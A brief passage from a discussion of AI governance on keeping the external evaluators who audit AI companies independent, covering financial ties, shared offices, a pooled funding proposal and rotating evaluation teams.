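All of these substitutes depend on evaluators who are free to publish bad news. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Edwards worries that evaluators who share an office with the company's staff will come to share their views. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund, so that no company pays the people who check it, and barring companies from dismissing them. Rotating the teams would help with the problem Edwards describes, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.
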